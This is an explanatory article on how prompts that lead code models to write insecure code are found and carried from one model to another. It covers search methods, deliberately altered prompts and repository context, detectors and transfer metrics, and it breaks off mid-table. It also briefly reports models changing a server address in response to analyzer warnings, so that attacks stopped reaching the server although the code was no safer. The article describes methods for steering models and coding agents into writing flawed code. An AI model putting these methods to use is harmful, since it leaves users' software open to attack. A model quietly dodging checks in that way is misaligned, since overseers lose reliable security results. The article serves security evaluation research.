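# Transfer of insecure-code prompts between code language models

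## How a prompt leads a model to write insecure code

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Programmers use code models directly or through a coding agent, a program that lets the model read and edit files and run tools over many steps. The resulting code often works but still has a security flaw. Some prompts lead to such flaws more often than others. A prompt is an *eliciting prompt* for a model if the model has written vulnerable code in response to it at least once.

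In *CodeLMSec Benchmark*, Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues (2023) used each of two models, CodeGen and ChatGPT, to find several hundred prompts that elicit insecure code ("non-secure prompts"). They then ran each model on the other's prompts. The *source model* is the one they used to find a prompt, and the *target model* is the one they then tested on it. The prompts *transfer* if the target writes insecure code more often on them than on comparable prompts that were not selected for eliciting it.

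Concerns about insecure output are about as old as AI code assistants. GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model, was released as a preview in 2021. Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested it that year and found about 40% of 1,689 Copilot programs vulnerable, according to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024).

### What the model receives

Copilot began as autocomplete. The programmer typed the start of a file, typically imports, a comment and a function header, and the model continued the text. Chat products instead accept an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a Java function that sorts numbers, sometimes with existing code pasted in.

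A coding agent starts with a task and a repository, the folders that hold a project's code. It searches the repository and opens files, and their contents are added to the model's prompt, so the person who wrote the task may never see the full prompt. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in real C and C++ projects. All five agents tested wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure.

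### One prompt, many possible programs

A code model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, write the probability of a whole output as

$$P(Y \mid X; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, X; \theta)$$

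where X is the prompt, Y is a program of m tokens and θ stands for the model's learned parameters. Every token depends on the ones before it, so an early choice can settle a later one. Once a model has imported a package, for example, it tends to use it.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Many studies instead draw tokens at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draws favor the most probable tokens. The same prompt can then produce both secure and insecure programs. The prompt's failure probability, p, is the total probability of all the insecure ones. Researchers can't compute p directly, so they estimate it by sampling programs and taking the share in which a detector finds a flaw, called the *vulnerable-code rate*.

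Whether a prompt counts as eliciting insecure code can depend on how many samples the researcher draws. If each sample is vulnerable with probability p, the chance of at least one vulnerable program among k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. For p = 0.1, that is 10% with one sample, 41% with five and 79% with fifteen. A single vulnerable program also does not show whether the prompt produces vulnerable code 5% or 50% of the time.

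Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove all the randomness from a model's output. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) got identical outputs at temperature 0 from a model on their own server. Two models they used through providers' interfaces still varied from run to run, so they ran each of those experiments three times and averaged the results.

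### A worked case: four lines of Flask

Researchers sort security flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a user's input changes the meaning of a database query. CWE-190 is integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a wrong value. Most studies test only some of the listed types. Hajipour and colleagues, for example, chose thirteen, eleven of them from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

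One of the thirteen is CWE-79, cross-site scripting, for which Hajipour and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT. The prompt is four lines of Python that import two functions from Flask, a library for web applications, and begin a comment. The comment describes a function that takes a name from the web request, reads an HTML template and replaces the template's placeholder with the name. ChatGPT finished the comment and wrote the function. The table shows a shortened version of the function's core next to a safe alternative.

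| Step | Vulnerable completion | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Read the input | `name = request.args.get("name")` | the same |
| Load the template | `page = open("shared_template.html").read()` | the same |
| Insert the name | `page = page.replace(PLACEHOLDER, name)` | `page = page.replace(PLACEHOLDER, html.escape(name))` |
| Send the page | `return make_response(page)` | the same |

The two pages are identical for a visitor named Ada, but they differ when the name contains HTML. Anyone can put markup into a link to the page and send it to a victim. The vulnerable program copies the markup into the page, and the victim's browser runs any script in it as though it came from the site. The function `html.escape`, from Python's standard library, replaces the characters that open and close HTML tags with codes, so the browser displays them as plain text. This is enough when the placeholder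 is in ordinary page text, but a placeholder inside a script block would need a different fix.

The prompt's wording probably contributes to the flaw, though it contains no request for insecure code. Flask has a template function that escapes values automatically, but the import line omits it and the comment describes simply replacing text, so the simplest program that fits those lines is vulnerable. Hajipour and colleagues also point to the training data, because developers train code models on public code that includes bugs. ChatGPT's completion returns an error if the name is missing, but this check has no effect on security.

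Models can differ considerably in how often they fail on the same kind of task. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks. On cross-site scripting, none of the working programs from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest flagship in the study, failed the security test, while Alibaba's Qwen models stayed at the maximum failure rate.

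### How researchers decide that a program is vulnerable

Static analysis searches code for flaws without running it. Bandit and Semgrep compare a program's structure with a list of rules. CodeQL turns the code into a database and can follow a value through the program. In the Flask case, it can trace a value from the web request to the finished page and detect that it was never escaped. Hajipour and colleagues chose CodeQL because it identifies the type of flaw and gives reproducible results without manual work.

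Static analyzers miss many vulnerable programs and also raise many false alarms. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two analyzers with a manual review of 1,080 programs from GPT-4o. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep found 54%, and 52% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep and the human reviewers passed similar shares of the programs, 60% and 61%, but disagreed on about a third of the individual programs.

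How well static analyzers detect insecure code depends on the tasks. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus, where many of the flaws have no pattern in the code for a rule to match, and the tools flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working programs that failed a security test. On RiskyPy, whose builders kept only tasks that set off the analyzers, an AI judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs safe. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that CodeQL caught none of 90 flaws, mostly integer overflows, for which a mathematical solver had produced a triggering input. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind a competing detector, so they have an interest in this result, but the gap is believable because finding an overflow takes arithmetic that rule-matching does not do.

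Analyzers also disagree with one another. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL and Snyk Code gave different results on the same C and C++ programs because each has its own rules, and CodeQL could process only files that compiled. CodeQL can therefore miss flaws from a model that writes a lot of broken code. Two models may also write the same flaw in different styles, and an analyzer's rules may match only one of them, which would distort a comparison between the models.

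Security tests run the program and attack it. A test of the Flask page would send markup as the name and check whether it appears unescaped in the reply. If it does, the page has the flaw. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the page is secure, because the test tries only the attacks its writers thought of.

Programs can also pass security tests for the wrong reasons. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) adopted an existing set of security tests and found that many inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. They had experts rewrite the tests. They also note that a program that does nothing passes every security test. Lunghi and colleagues found that models changed a server's network address in response to an analyzer's warning. The attacks could no longer reach the server, so the attack rate fell although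 the code was no safer. Recent benchmarks therefore require programs to pass functional tests as well.

Human review works well when the question is narrow. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program for one named CWE. On the 108 programs that two reviewers read, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers a broader question, whether a program was secure at all. The engineers agreed on 33 of 50 programs, a kappa of 0.36. One rated 30 of the programs secure, and the other rated 17 secure.

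### How often current models fail

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested models on CWEval, a benchmark of tasks that involve a security-relevant operation, using prompts that do not mention security. They drew 100 programs per task from each model and ran functional and security tests on them. For the newest flagship models from seven families, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but failed the security test. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, roughly three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

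Larger and harder tasks give worse results. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six coding agents. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. These results overstate how often agents write insecure code in everyday programming, because each task is set where a real project once had a flaw and the selection favoured difficult cases. CWEval probably overstates that rate too, though by less, because its tasks are security-relevant.

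### Three kinds of eliciting prompt

Some eliciting prompts are ordinary tasks on which models happen to fail. They describe a working program and do nothing to steer the model toward a flaw. Examples include the specifications of Wu and colleagues and the requests of Blain and Noiseux, one of which is for a C function that reads a series of integers into an array. These prompts were still written for studies, and Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) object in *WildCode Revisited* that such scenarios may not resemble real use. They instead examined 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations that contain code. They found that the code was often insecure and that users seldom asked about security, which supports the earlier work.

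Other prompts, including the Flask prompt, look just as natural but come from a search. Hajipour and colleagues used ChatGPT itself to write many candidate openings and kept the ones that led to at least one flaw. The collection as a whole is unusual because the search discards the prompts on which the model did well, so a high failure rate on the source model partly results from that selection.

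Some prompts, or the code around them, have been altered on purpose. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) describes a system that starts with tasks a model already solves correctly and securely, adds usability requirements that favour an insecure solution, and then confirms the flaw with tests and exploits. Sun and colleagues also added insecure neighbouring code deliberately in their experiments, but for measurement rather than attack. A failure rate from altered prompts reflects the strength of the alteration more than the model's usual behaviour, so a target model may resist the alteration and still fail on ordinary tasks.

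### Why carry prompts from one model to another

Searching for these prompts takes a lot of work because the researcher has to generate candidates, sample several programs from each, analyse every program, and then start again for the next model. Even a fixed set of tasks can require many programs. The study by Santos de Moura and colleagues covers 380,800.

A new search is even harder on closed models. Outsiders cannot inspect the parameters, so they must estimate failure probabilities from queries that the vendor controls and charges for. Santos de Moura and colleagues had a budget of US$600 for eight proprietary models. They also wanted to use a temperature of 0.8 for every model, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini accept only a temperature of 1. Vendors may also block requests. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts.

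Comparing models also requires a common set of prompts. If each model were tested only on prompts found by a search on that model, a high count of insecure outputs could mean that the model was less secure or that the search was more successful. Hajipour and colleagues therefore assembled 280 prompts, 200 for Python and 80 for C, using GPT-4 and Code Llama-34B as source models, and gave the same set to five models. One of the five was Code Llama-13B, a smaller relative of Code Llama-34B. The comparison is fair only if the failures these prompts cause are not specific to the two source models and their relatives.

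## Finding failing prompts on the first model

A researcher who wants prompts that elicit insecure code can write tasks that look risky, or can run a search and keep the prompts that made a particular model fail. Prompts selected by search may work better on that model than on any other, which matters for transfer.

### Scenarios written by hand

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) prepared three incomplete Python or C programs for each of 18 CWE types. They took some from CodeQL's documentation and some from MITRE's examples, and wrote the rest themselves. None contained a flaw, but a naive completion would add one. GitHub Copilot then generated up to 25 completions per program. CodeQL checked most completions only for the program's CWE type, and the researchers checked the others by eye.

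The flaw appeared in 477 of 1,084 valid programs, or 44%. (The better-known figure of about 40% also covers two smaller experiments, on prompt wording and on hardware designs.) The rate ranged from 0% to 100% across scenarios. In one scenario, the task was to write C code that lists a directory of the user's choice, and all 21 completions allowed command injection. In another, the task was to write a Python function that redirects web requests only if they are for one given domain, and none of the 18 completions had the flaw.

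Pearce and colleagues kept both scenarios, so their set has no source model. It is a sample of tasks that people considered risky, regardless of how Copilot handled them. Other researchers can run it on a new model without a selection effect from Copilot's failures. He and Vechev (2023) report in *Large Language Models for Code* that a later study did this and again found about 40% of the programs insecure.

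A single handwritten prompt can miss how much the rate of vulnerable programs varies between versions of the same task. In the experiment on wording, Pearce and colleagues made 17 versions of one task, a function that removes an email address from a database. With the original version, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection. Rewording the comment raised this to 10 of 25, which could be chance, and misspelling words throughout the file raised it to 13 of 23. Changes to the surrounding code had much larger effects. None of 18 programs were vulnerable when a safe database function appeared above the task, but 17 of 18 were when that function was insecure.

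Hajipour and colleagues tested how far a few human examples go. They took known vulnerable programs, four for each type of flaw, and cut each one off before the flaw. They then had CodeGen and ChatGPT complete the openings. CodeGen produced 59 vulnerable Python programs, but none with command injection (CWE-78), log injection (CWE-117) or open redirects (CWE-601), which send a visitor to a site of the attacker's choice. ChatGPT produced 47, with no SQL injection and no log injection. The search described below found all of these types on the same models. (The paper's text lists cross-site scripting among the types CodeGen missed, but its table shows 21 such programs. The later thesis version of the work names command injection instead.)

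This comparison is a little unfair to people because the search produced up to 25 prompts per type of flaw, against four handwritten ones. Some of its advantage comes from that larger number. A team with enough time could presumably write 25 as well, but it would have to do so again for every new type of flaw.

### Having the model write the openings

Hajipour and colleagues treat a code model as a function F. Given an opening x, it returns a completion y = F(x), and x and y together make the program. The researchers want to go the other way, from a vulnerable completion v to an opening that is likely to produce it:

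$$x \approx F^{-1}(v)$$

Outsiders cannot compute such an inverse for a closed model. There is no unique one anyway, because many openings can lead to the same completion. The researchers approximate it with few-shot prompting, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern. If v₁ to v₃ are vulnerable completions and x₁ to x₃ their openings, the approximation is

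$$F^{-1}(v_4) \approx F(v_1, x_1, v_2, x_2, v_3, x_3, v_4)$$

The search has five steps:

1. The researchers collect four short vulnerable programs for a type of flaw. Their sources include CodeQL's documentation and the scenarios of Pearce and colleagues.
2. They split each program by hand. The opening holds the imports, the function header and usually a comment, and the remainder holds the flaw. The Python programs average about 90 tokens, half of them in the opening.
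3. They show the model three of the programs in reverse, with the flawed remainder before the opening. They add the remainder of the fourth program and a few of its imports, and the model writes a new opening.
4. They give each new opening back to the same model as an ordinary prompt, and the model completes it.
5. They discard duplicates and programs with syntax errors, and scan the others with CodeQL.

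The order of examples affects what a model writes, so the researchers shuffled the four programs into five different orders. From each order they sampled five openings, and from each opening five completions, which gives 125 programs per type of flaw. CodeGen just continues text, but ChatGPT also needed an instruction to define a function and describe the task in a comment. The instruction did not ask for insecure code.

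The model writes new openings that resemble those in its prompt, and CodeQL then determines which of the new ones lead to a flaw. "Inverse" is a loose name for this, because the model never runs backwards. Hajipour's (2024) doctoral thesis, *AI Code Generation Models*, drops the term and describes the same procedure as few-shot prompting. The examples are essential. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only the flawed part of a program, it often could not write a usable opening, especially in C.

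Hajipour and colleagues varied CodeGen's sampling temperature separately for writing the openings and for completing them. The temperature for the openings had a large effect on the number of vulnerable programs, while the temperature for the completions had little effect.

The method needs only text input and output, so it works on commercial products. The researchers tried it by hand on Copilot, through its editor extension, for four types of flaw. They obtained 109 prompts and 783 programs, and CodeQL flagged 243 of the programs.

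### How much vulnerable code to show

The procedure above is called FS-Code. Hajipour and colleagues compared it with two variants that show the model less. FS-Prompt shows several openings without the flawed code that followed them. OS-Prompt shows a single opening and some imports. The table gives the number of vulnerable programs from each variant and, for comparison, from the handcut openings.

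| Method | CodeGen, Python | ChatGPT, Python | CodeGen, C | ChatGPT, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Code | 124 | 501 | 140 | 232 |
| FS-Prompt | 94 | 484 | 97 | 206 |
| OS-Prompt | 113 | 354 | 129 | 141 |
| Handcut openings | 59 | 47 | 32 | 24 |

FS-Code has the highest count in every column, and the researchers used it for the rest of their work, but its lead is not always convincing. On ChatGPT it found only 17 more vulnerable Python programs than FS-Prompt, out of up to 1,250 samples each. The five programs generated from each opening tend to turn out alike, so a few openings that happened to work well could account for the gap.

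The breakdown by type of flaw gives a better reason to prefer FS-Code. CodeQL also flagged some programs for flaws outside the types under study. Without these, ChatGPT's Python counts are 440 for FS-Code, 386 for FS-Prompt and 315 for OS-Prompt, so showing the model flawed code seems to help it write openings for the intended flaw. The difference is clearest for code injection (CWE-94), with 35 programs from FS-Code against 8 and 5 from the variants. FS-Code has no such advantage on CodeGen, where it ties with OS-Prompt at 97. But 68 of OS-Prompt's 97 are path traversal or cross-site scripting, while FS-Code's are spread more evenly over the types.

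ChatGPT's much higher totals do not show that it was the less secure model, because they count only the programs left after removing duplicates and those with syntax errors, and the two models completed different openings. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's totals were higher because it writes more complex code, which leaves more room for flaws, or because its training data differed.

### One vulnerable program is enough

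To collect prompts for the transfer test, Hajipour and colleagues ran FS-Code on a larger scale, with 15 openings from each of the five orders and 15 completions per opening. They called an opening "promising" if at least one of its completions was vulnerable. After removing duplicates, they had 544 openings from CodeGen (309 for Python and 235 for C) and 601 from ChatGPT (410 and 191).

The rule is lenient, since an opening passes if just one of its 15 completions is vulnerable. Each model could write at most 1,050 openings in this run, so more than half of them passed. An opening that elicits vulnerable code 5% of the time has a 54% chance of passing, compared with 17% if the rule required two vulnerable programs. The 544 and 601 openings that passed are therefore a mix of prompts that nearly always elicit a flaw and prompts that did so once by chance.

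A lenient rule also lets a single false alarm qualify a prompt, though this was probably uncommon here. Hajipour reports a manual check of 140 programs that CodeQL had flagged, which confirmed 135 of them (96%). That is far higher than the 67% that Firouzi and Ghafari found for CodeQL on GPT-4o's programs, perhaps because the programs Hajipour reports on contain only a few functions each. However, the check sampled programs rather than prompts, and a typical flagged program comes from a prompt that produced many flagged programs. Prompts that qualified on a single flag are the most likely to be mistakes, but they contribute only a small part of such a sample.

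A lenient rule is useful because a stricter one would remove prompts that expose rare flaws along with those that failed only by chance, and a programmer who accepts thousands of completions will eventually meet a flaw with a 5% rate. For a study of transfer, it is best to keep the prompts that rarely fail but record how often each one does.

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A generator model writes ordinary Python tasks from MITRE's examples and removes any mention of attacks or weaknesses. The model under test completes the tasks, and the researchers keep those on which Semgrep finds a flaw. This rule resembles that of Hajipour and colleagues, but the *SecureForge* researchers then make variations of each remaining task and run each variation repeatedly to estimate its failure probability.

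They treat that probability as uncertain and describe it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to turn counts of failures and successes into a range of plausible rates. After n runs with an estimated rate of p, the variance of the distribution is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}$$

Sampling stops once the variance of a prompt's estimated failure rate is below 0.015. A prompt that fails half the time needs about 16 runs, and one that fails a tenth of the time needs about six. The estimates are still rough, with a standard deviation of up to 12 percentage points, but they can distinguish a prompt that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 60%.

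The estimates also steer the search. From a prompt x, a language model writes a rephrased version x′, and the search moves to x′ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(x')}{p_{\text{fail}}(x)}\right)$$

The search always accepts a new version of the prompt if it fails more often than the last accepted one, and accepts it half of the time if it fails half as often. Each step starts from the last accepted version, so the prompts can drift far from the original. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that can't be written down directly. Einstein and colleagues found up to twice as many new failing prompts this way as by repeatedly rephrasing the original.

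The formula treats every fluent prompt as equally likely to come from a user, which the researchers assume for convenience. The resulting collection shows where one model fails, but not how often programmers make such requests. In the study's headline result, the models produced flagged programs 23% of the time on 250 prompts, even with instructions to write secure code and a description of the relevant weakness. The search had chosen those prompts because they led to flaws, so the rate on ordinary tasks could be much lower.

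### Starting from tasks the model gets right

*Usability as a Weapon* starts with tasks that the model completes securely and changes the requests so that it fails. *NameTrap* (2026) instead changes the surrounding code by renaming variables and functions in a file that a coding agent will read.

If the model writes secure code for the original task and insecure code for the altered one, the researcher can attribute the flaw to the change with some confidence. FS-Code does not allow this comparison, because an opening that the model wrote has no secure original. However, a study that discards every task the model already fails cannot measure how often the model fails on unaltered tasks. When testing the altered prompts on another model, the researcher can attribute a failure to the change only if that model handles the original task securely.

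A method that edits a prompt repeatedly can also end up fitted to one model. An extreme case is He and Vechev's method, which leaves the prompt's text unchanged and trains a short sequence of numerical vectors that the model processes as if they came from text it had already read. With one such sequence, the share of secure programs written by a version of CodeGen fell from 59.1% to 36.8%, while the model's ability to write working code stayed about the same. The vectors have the shape of that model's internal states, so a model with different dimensions could not use them.

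Natural wording avoids this problem, since any code model can read it. It is also closer to what programmers write, and a defender can't dismiss the failures as the result of a trick. Hajipour and colleagues tested adding a request for secure code to the instruction for completing openings. ChatGPT produced 110 vulnerable programs in 375 samples with the request and 114 in 375 without it, so the flaws evidently did not depend on the lack of a reminder.

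Natural text can still describe a task poorly. The openings from FS-Code are short, and Hajipour notes that their purpose is not always well defined, so there is no clear way to test whether a completion works. Einstein and colleagues have a model write functional tests along with each task, so they can count programs that work but are insecure.

### When the source model is also the author

In FS-Code, the source model writes the candidate openings, and its failures determine which ones are kept. Both steps could make the prompts specific to that model. A model tends to write openings with the libraries and phrasing it learned best, and it may then complete them with the insecure patterns that go with those libraries. ChatGPT's openings also reflect the instruction to include comprehensive comments, which CodeGen did not receive.

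Having the model write its own prompts is convenient because the researcher needs access to only one model and the openings suit its style of input. Later projects also use model-written prompts, though not always in this form. *PurpCode* (2025) has a model turn vulnerable code into neutral-sounding requests. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) has a model invent a plausible repository and then write a coding task for it. Both projects aim to train models that write safer code.

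Prompts from different source models could instead be alike, because CodeGen and ChatGPT both wrote theirs from the same four examples per type of flaw. Hajipour and colleagues found that FS-Code often partly reconstructs the example it started from. If two models fail on each other's prompts, they may share a weakness, or they may both be completing variations on the same few textbook programs.

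The two collections cannot separate these influences, because each model was tested only on its own openings. A cleaner experiment would have a third model write one pool of candidate openings from a wide range of examples. Each source model would complete the whole pool, and the researchers would list each model's failures separately. The author and examples would be the same for both lists, so any difference between them would come from the models' failures.

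## Running the prompts on other models and measuring transfer

A test of transfer needs both the eliciting prompts and a comparison set of *control prompts*, which cover similar tasks but were chosen without regard to whether a model failed on them. Small differences in how the models are run can look like transfer or hide it.

### Keep the prompts word for word

Every model should receive the same text, because tiny changes to a prompt can affect the security of the generated code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, altered CWEval's prompts by one character, three characters or one token and ran them on three open models. In one case, a stray letter after the word "otherwise" led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. The researchers tried 18 changes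 to each token, and usually only a few altered the result. Even fixing a typo before running a prompt on the target model means testing a slightly different prompt.

Rewording a prompt sometimes has little effect, but nobody can know beforehand which edits are harmless. In *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rephrase a prompt as a student's question. The share of secure programs from SafeCoder, a model trained for secure coding, fell only from 89.0% to 86.3%.

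Chat models complicate this step because they usually need an instruction around the prompt. Hajipour and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was a Python developer and should complete the code, but gave CodeGen only the opening. A difference between the two models' rates could come partly from that instruction. Giving CodeGen the same instruction would not make the conditions equal, since its developers did not train it to follow instructions. It is better to keep each model's instruction the same for eliciting and control prompts and compare the two results within each model.

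### Run every list on every model

The results go into a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target. The diagonal holds the same-model rates, and the other cells hold the cross-model rates. Each column shows how one target handles different lists of prompts, so the target's general level of security is the same throughout the column. With only one source model, a low cross-model rate could mean that the target is secure or that the list is weak.

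Fresh samples are also needed from the source model on its own prompts (the diagonal of the transfer matrix), because the samples from the search overstate how often it writes vulnerable code, a selection effect. If a prompt was kept because at least one of five samples was vulnerable, its recorded rate is at least 20%, even if its true rate is 5%. *NameTrap* uses a new session for every attempt, and in one of its configurations, files that had led a model to write insecure code during the search never did so again.

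### Use the same detector and settings

Every model's code should go through the same analyzer, because analyzers give different results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports security scores about 25% lower with the analyzers Bearer and Bandit than with CodeQL.

The number of programs counted as vulnerable also depends on how detectors are combined. *SecDrift* (2026) counts a program as vulnerable if either Bandit or Semgrep flags it, which gave 515 programs. Both tools flagged 363 of them, so requiring agreement would have cut the count by 30%.

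Even a single detector can make more mistakes on one model's code than on another's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

$$E[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the detector is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. The first figure fits a detector that flags 90% of the bad outputs and 30% of the good ones, and the second fits one that flags 76% and 16%. Their subject is jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its rules, but the formula applies to any detector. To check for this problem,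 a researcher can review some flagged and some unflagged programs from each model by hand.

The token limit caps how much code each model can write. Hajipour and colleagues allowed 150 tokens in their transfer test. A model that starts with long comments may reach such a limit before it writes the risky line. The same limit also lets some models write more text than others, because models divide text into tokens differently. Sternfeld and colleagues report that CWEval's C prompts average 145 tokens for CodeLlama and 119 for Qwen3-Coder, so Qwen3-Coder can fit about a fifth more text of that kind into the same limit. The safest approach is to set the limit high enough for nearly all programs to finish and to record the ones that don't.

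Studies disagree about whether a higher temperature makes code more or less secure. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports the opposite, with high temperatures raising the share of secure programs by an average of 38.2 percentage points. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), temperature changed the vulnerability rates, but they stayed higher for poorly written prompts. A comparison between two sets of prompts may therefore hold at several temperatures. Comparisons between models run at different temperatures are hard to interpret, so if a target accepts only a temperature of 1, the source should also run at 1.

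Setting the temperature to zero changes what the test measures, because each prompt then nearly always produces the same program and its rate of insecure code is close to either 0% or 100%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, doing so triples the variance between questions.

### Count refusals and broken code separately

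Models sometimes refuse a request, write only an explanation, or produce code that the detector can't read. Counting these responses as secure makes a model that often writes broken code look safe, while leaving them out can produce a rate based on very few programs. For one model and coding agent, *NameTrap* reports a rate of 5% over all attempts and 50% over the readable ones. Researchers should therefore report both rates. If none of the output is readable, the rate should be reported as undefined, not zero. *MisleadQA* (2026) treats rates with a zero denominator the same way.

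Readable code may not work. Tessa and colleagues cite a secure code generation method that scored 71.91% on security alone and 29.14% when the programs also had to work.

### Run control prompts on every target

If a target model writes insecure code in 30% of samples on another model's eliciting prompts, that could be its normal rate for such tasks. Control prompts measure the normal rate, and they should match the eliciting prompts in programming language, type of flaw, length and format. A random sample of all the candidate prompts from before selection works well, because it has the same author and style. Using only the rejected candidates could exaggerate the effect of selection, because the source model did well on them and they may be easier for the target too.

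Each target model needs its own control result because models differ in how often they fail on ordinary tasks. If prompts were altered on purpose, some controls should have a harmless alteration of the same kind. In *NameTrap*, randomly renaming variables and functions was enough to produce flagged code 11.8% of the time, averaged over six agents. The rate on unaltered files was 0%, but the researchers had kept only files on which the agents had not written the flaw in ten attempts.

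### Four measures of transfer

Suppose that source A supplied n prompts and target B writes K programs for each. Let v<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the detector flags program j from prompt i, and 0 otherwise. The vulnerable-code rate is then:

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{ij}$$

The hit share is the share of prompts with at least one flagged program:

$$H_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} v_{ij}$$

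The transfer ratio divides the target's rate by the source's rate on the same prompts:

$$Q_{A \to B} = \frac{R_{A \to B}}{R_{A \to A}}$$

The excess is the target's rate on the eliciting prompts minus its rate on control prompts, written C:

$$E_{A \to B} = R_{A \to B} - R_{C \to B}$$

The share of prompts with at least one hit rises with the number of samples per prompt. *SOSecure* (2025) defines vulnerable@k as the probability of at least one vulnerable program among k samples, and *Usability as a Weapon* also counts a transfer as successful after a single hit. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one jailbreaking method got 392 attempts per request and its rival got one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one hit. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a temperature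 of 2.0, and got at least one hit on 83% of the requests.

The hit share is still useful for finding out whether a model can produce a flaw at all.

The ratio depends on the source's rate as much as on the target's. If the source's rate doubles while the target's stays the same, the ratio halves. The excess matches the definition of transfer most closely, but the target's failure rate on control samples limits how large it can be. A target that fails on 90% of control samples can't have an excess of more than 10 percentage points.

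### An example with four prompts

The four measures can produce very different values for the same data. In this invented example, the source and target models each write five programs for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Vulnerable programs, source | Vulnerable programs, target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

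Every prompt has at least one hit on the target, so the hit share is 100%. The vulnerable-code rate is 4/20 (20%) for the target and 12/20 (60%) for the source, so the target-to-source ratio is 0.33. If the target also writes vulnerable code 20% of the time on control prompts, the excess is zero and there is no evidence of transfer.

A target with a normal rate of 20% can reach the hit share of 100% without any transfer. Five samples from a prompt with that rate include at least one vulnerable program 67% of the time, so all four prompts would have a hit about one time in five. A hit share therefore needs a comparison with control prompts too.

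The ratio can't replace the comparison with the control rate. It would be 0.33 whether the control rate were 5% or 35%, but the excess would be 15 points in the first case and −15 points in the second. The results for individual prompts also give reason to doubt transfer, since the target fails as often on prompts where the source rarely fails as on those where it always fails.

### Checking a published set of ratios

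In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) measured transfer with the ratio. They ran 2,800 trials on CodeT5+, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, covering five types of flaw. A quarter of the trials used neutral prompts. The rest used one of three techniques: a direct instruction to write insecure code, a subtle hint, or an insecure example to imitate.

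For the transfer test, they took the adversarial prompts with a vulnerable-code rate of at least 25% on one model and ran them unchanged on the other three. They kept the temperature and token limit constant and used fixed versions of the commercial models, so the basic procedure was sound. The table shows their ratios, with the ratios that follow from each model's overall rate on adversarial prompts in brackets. Those overall rates were 22.7% for CodeT5+, 18.3% for CodeLlama, 68.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.0% for GPT-4.

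| Source | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
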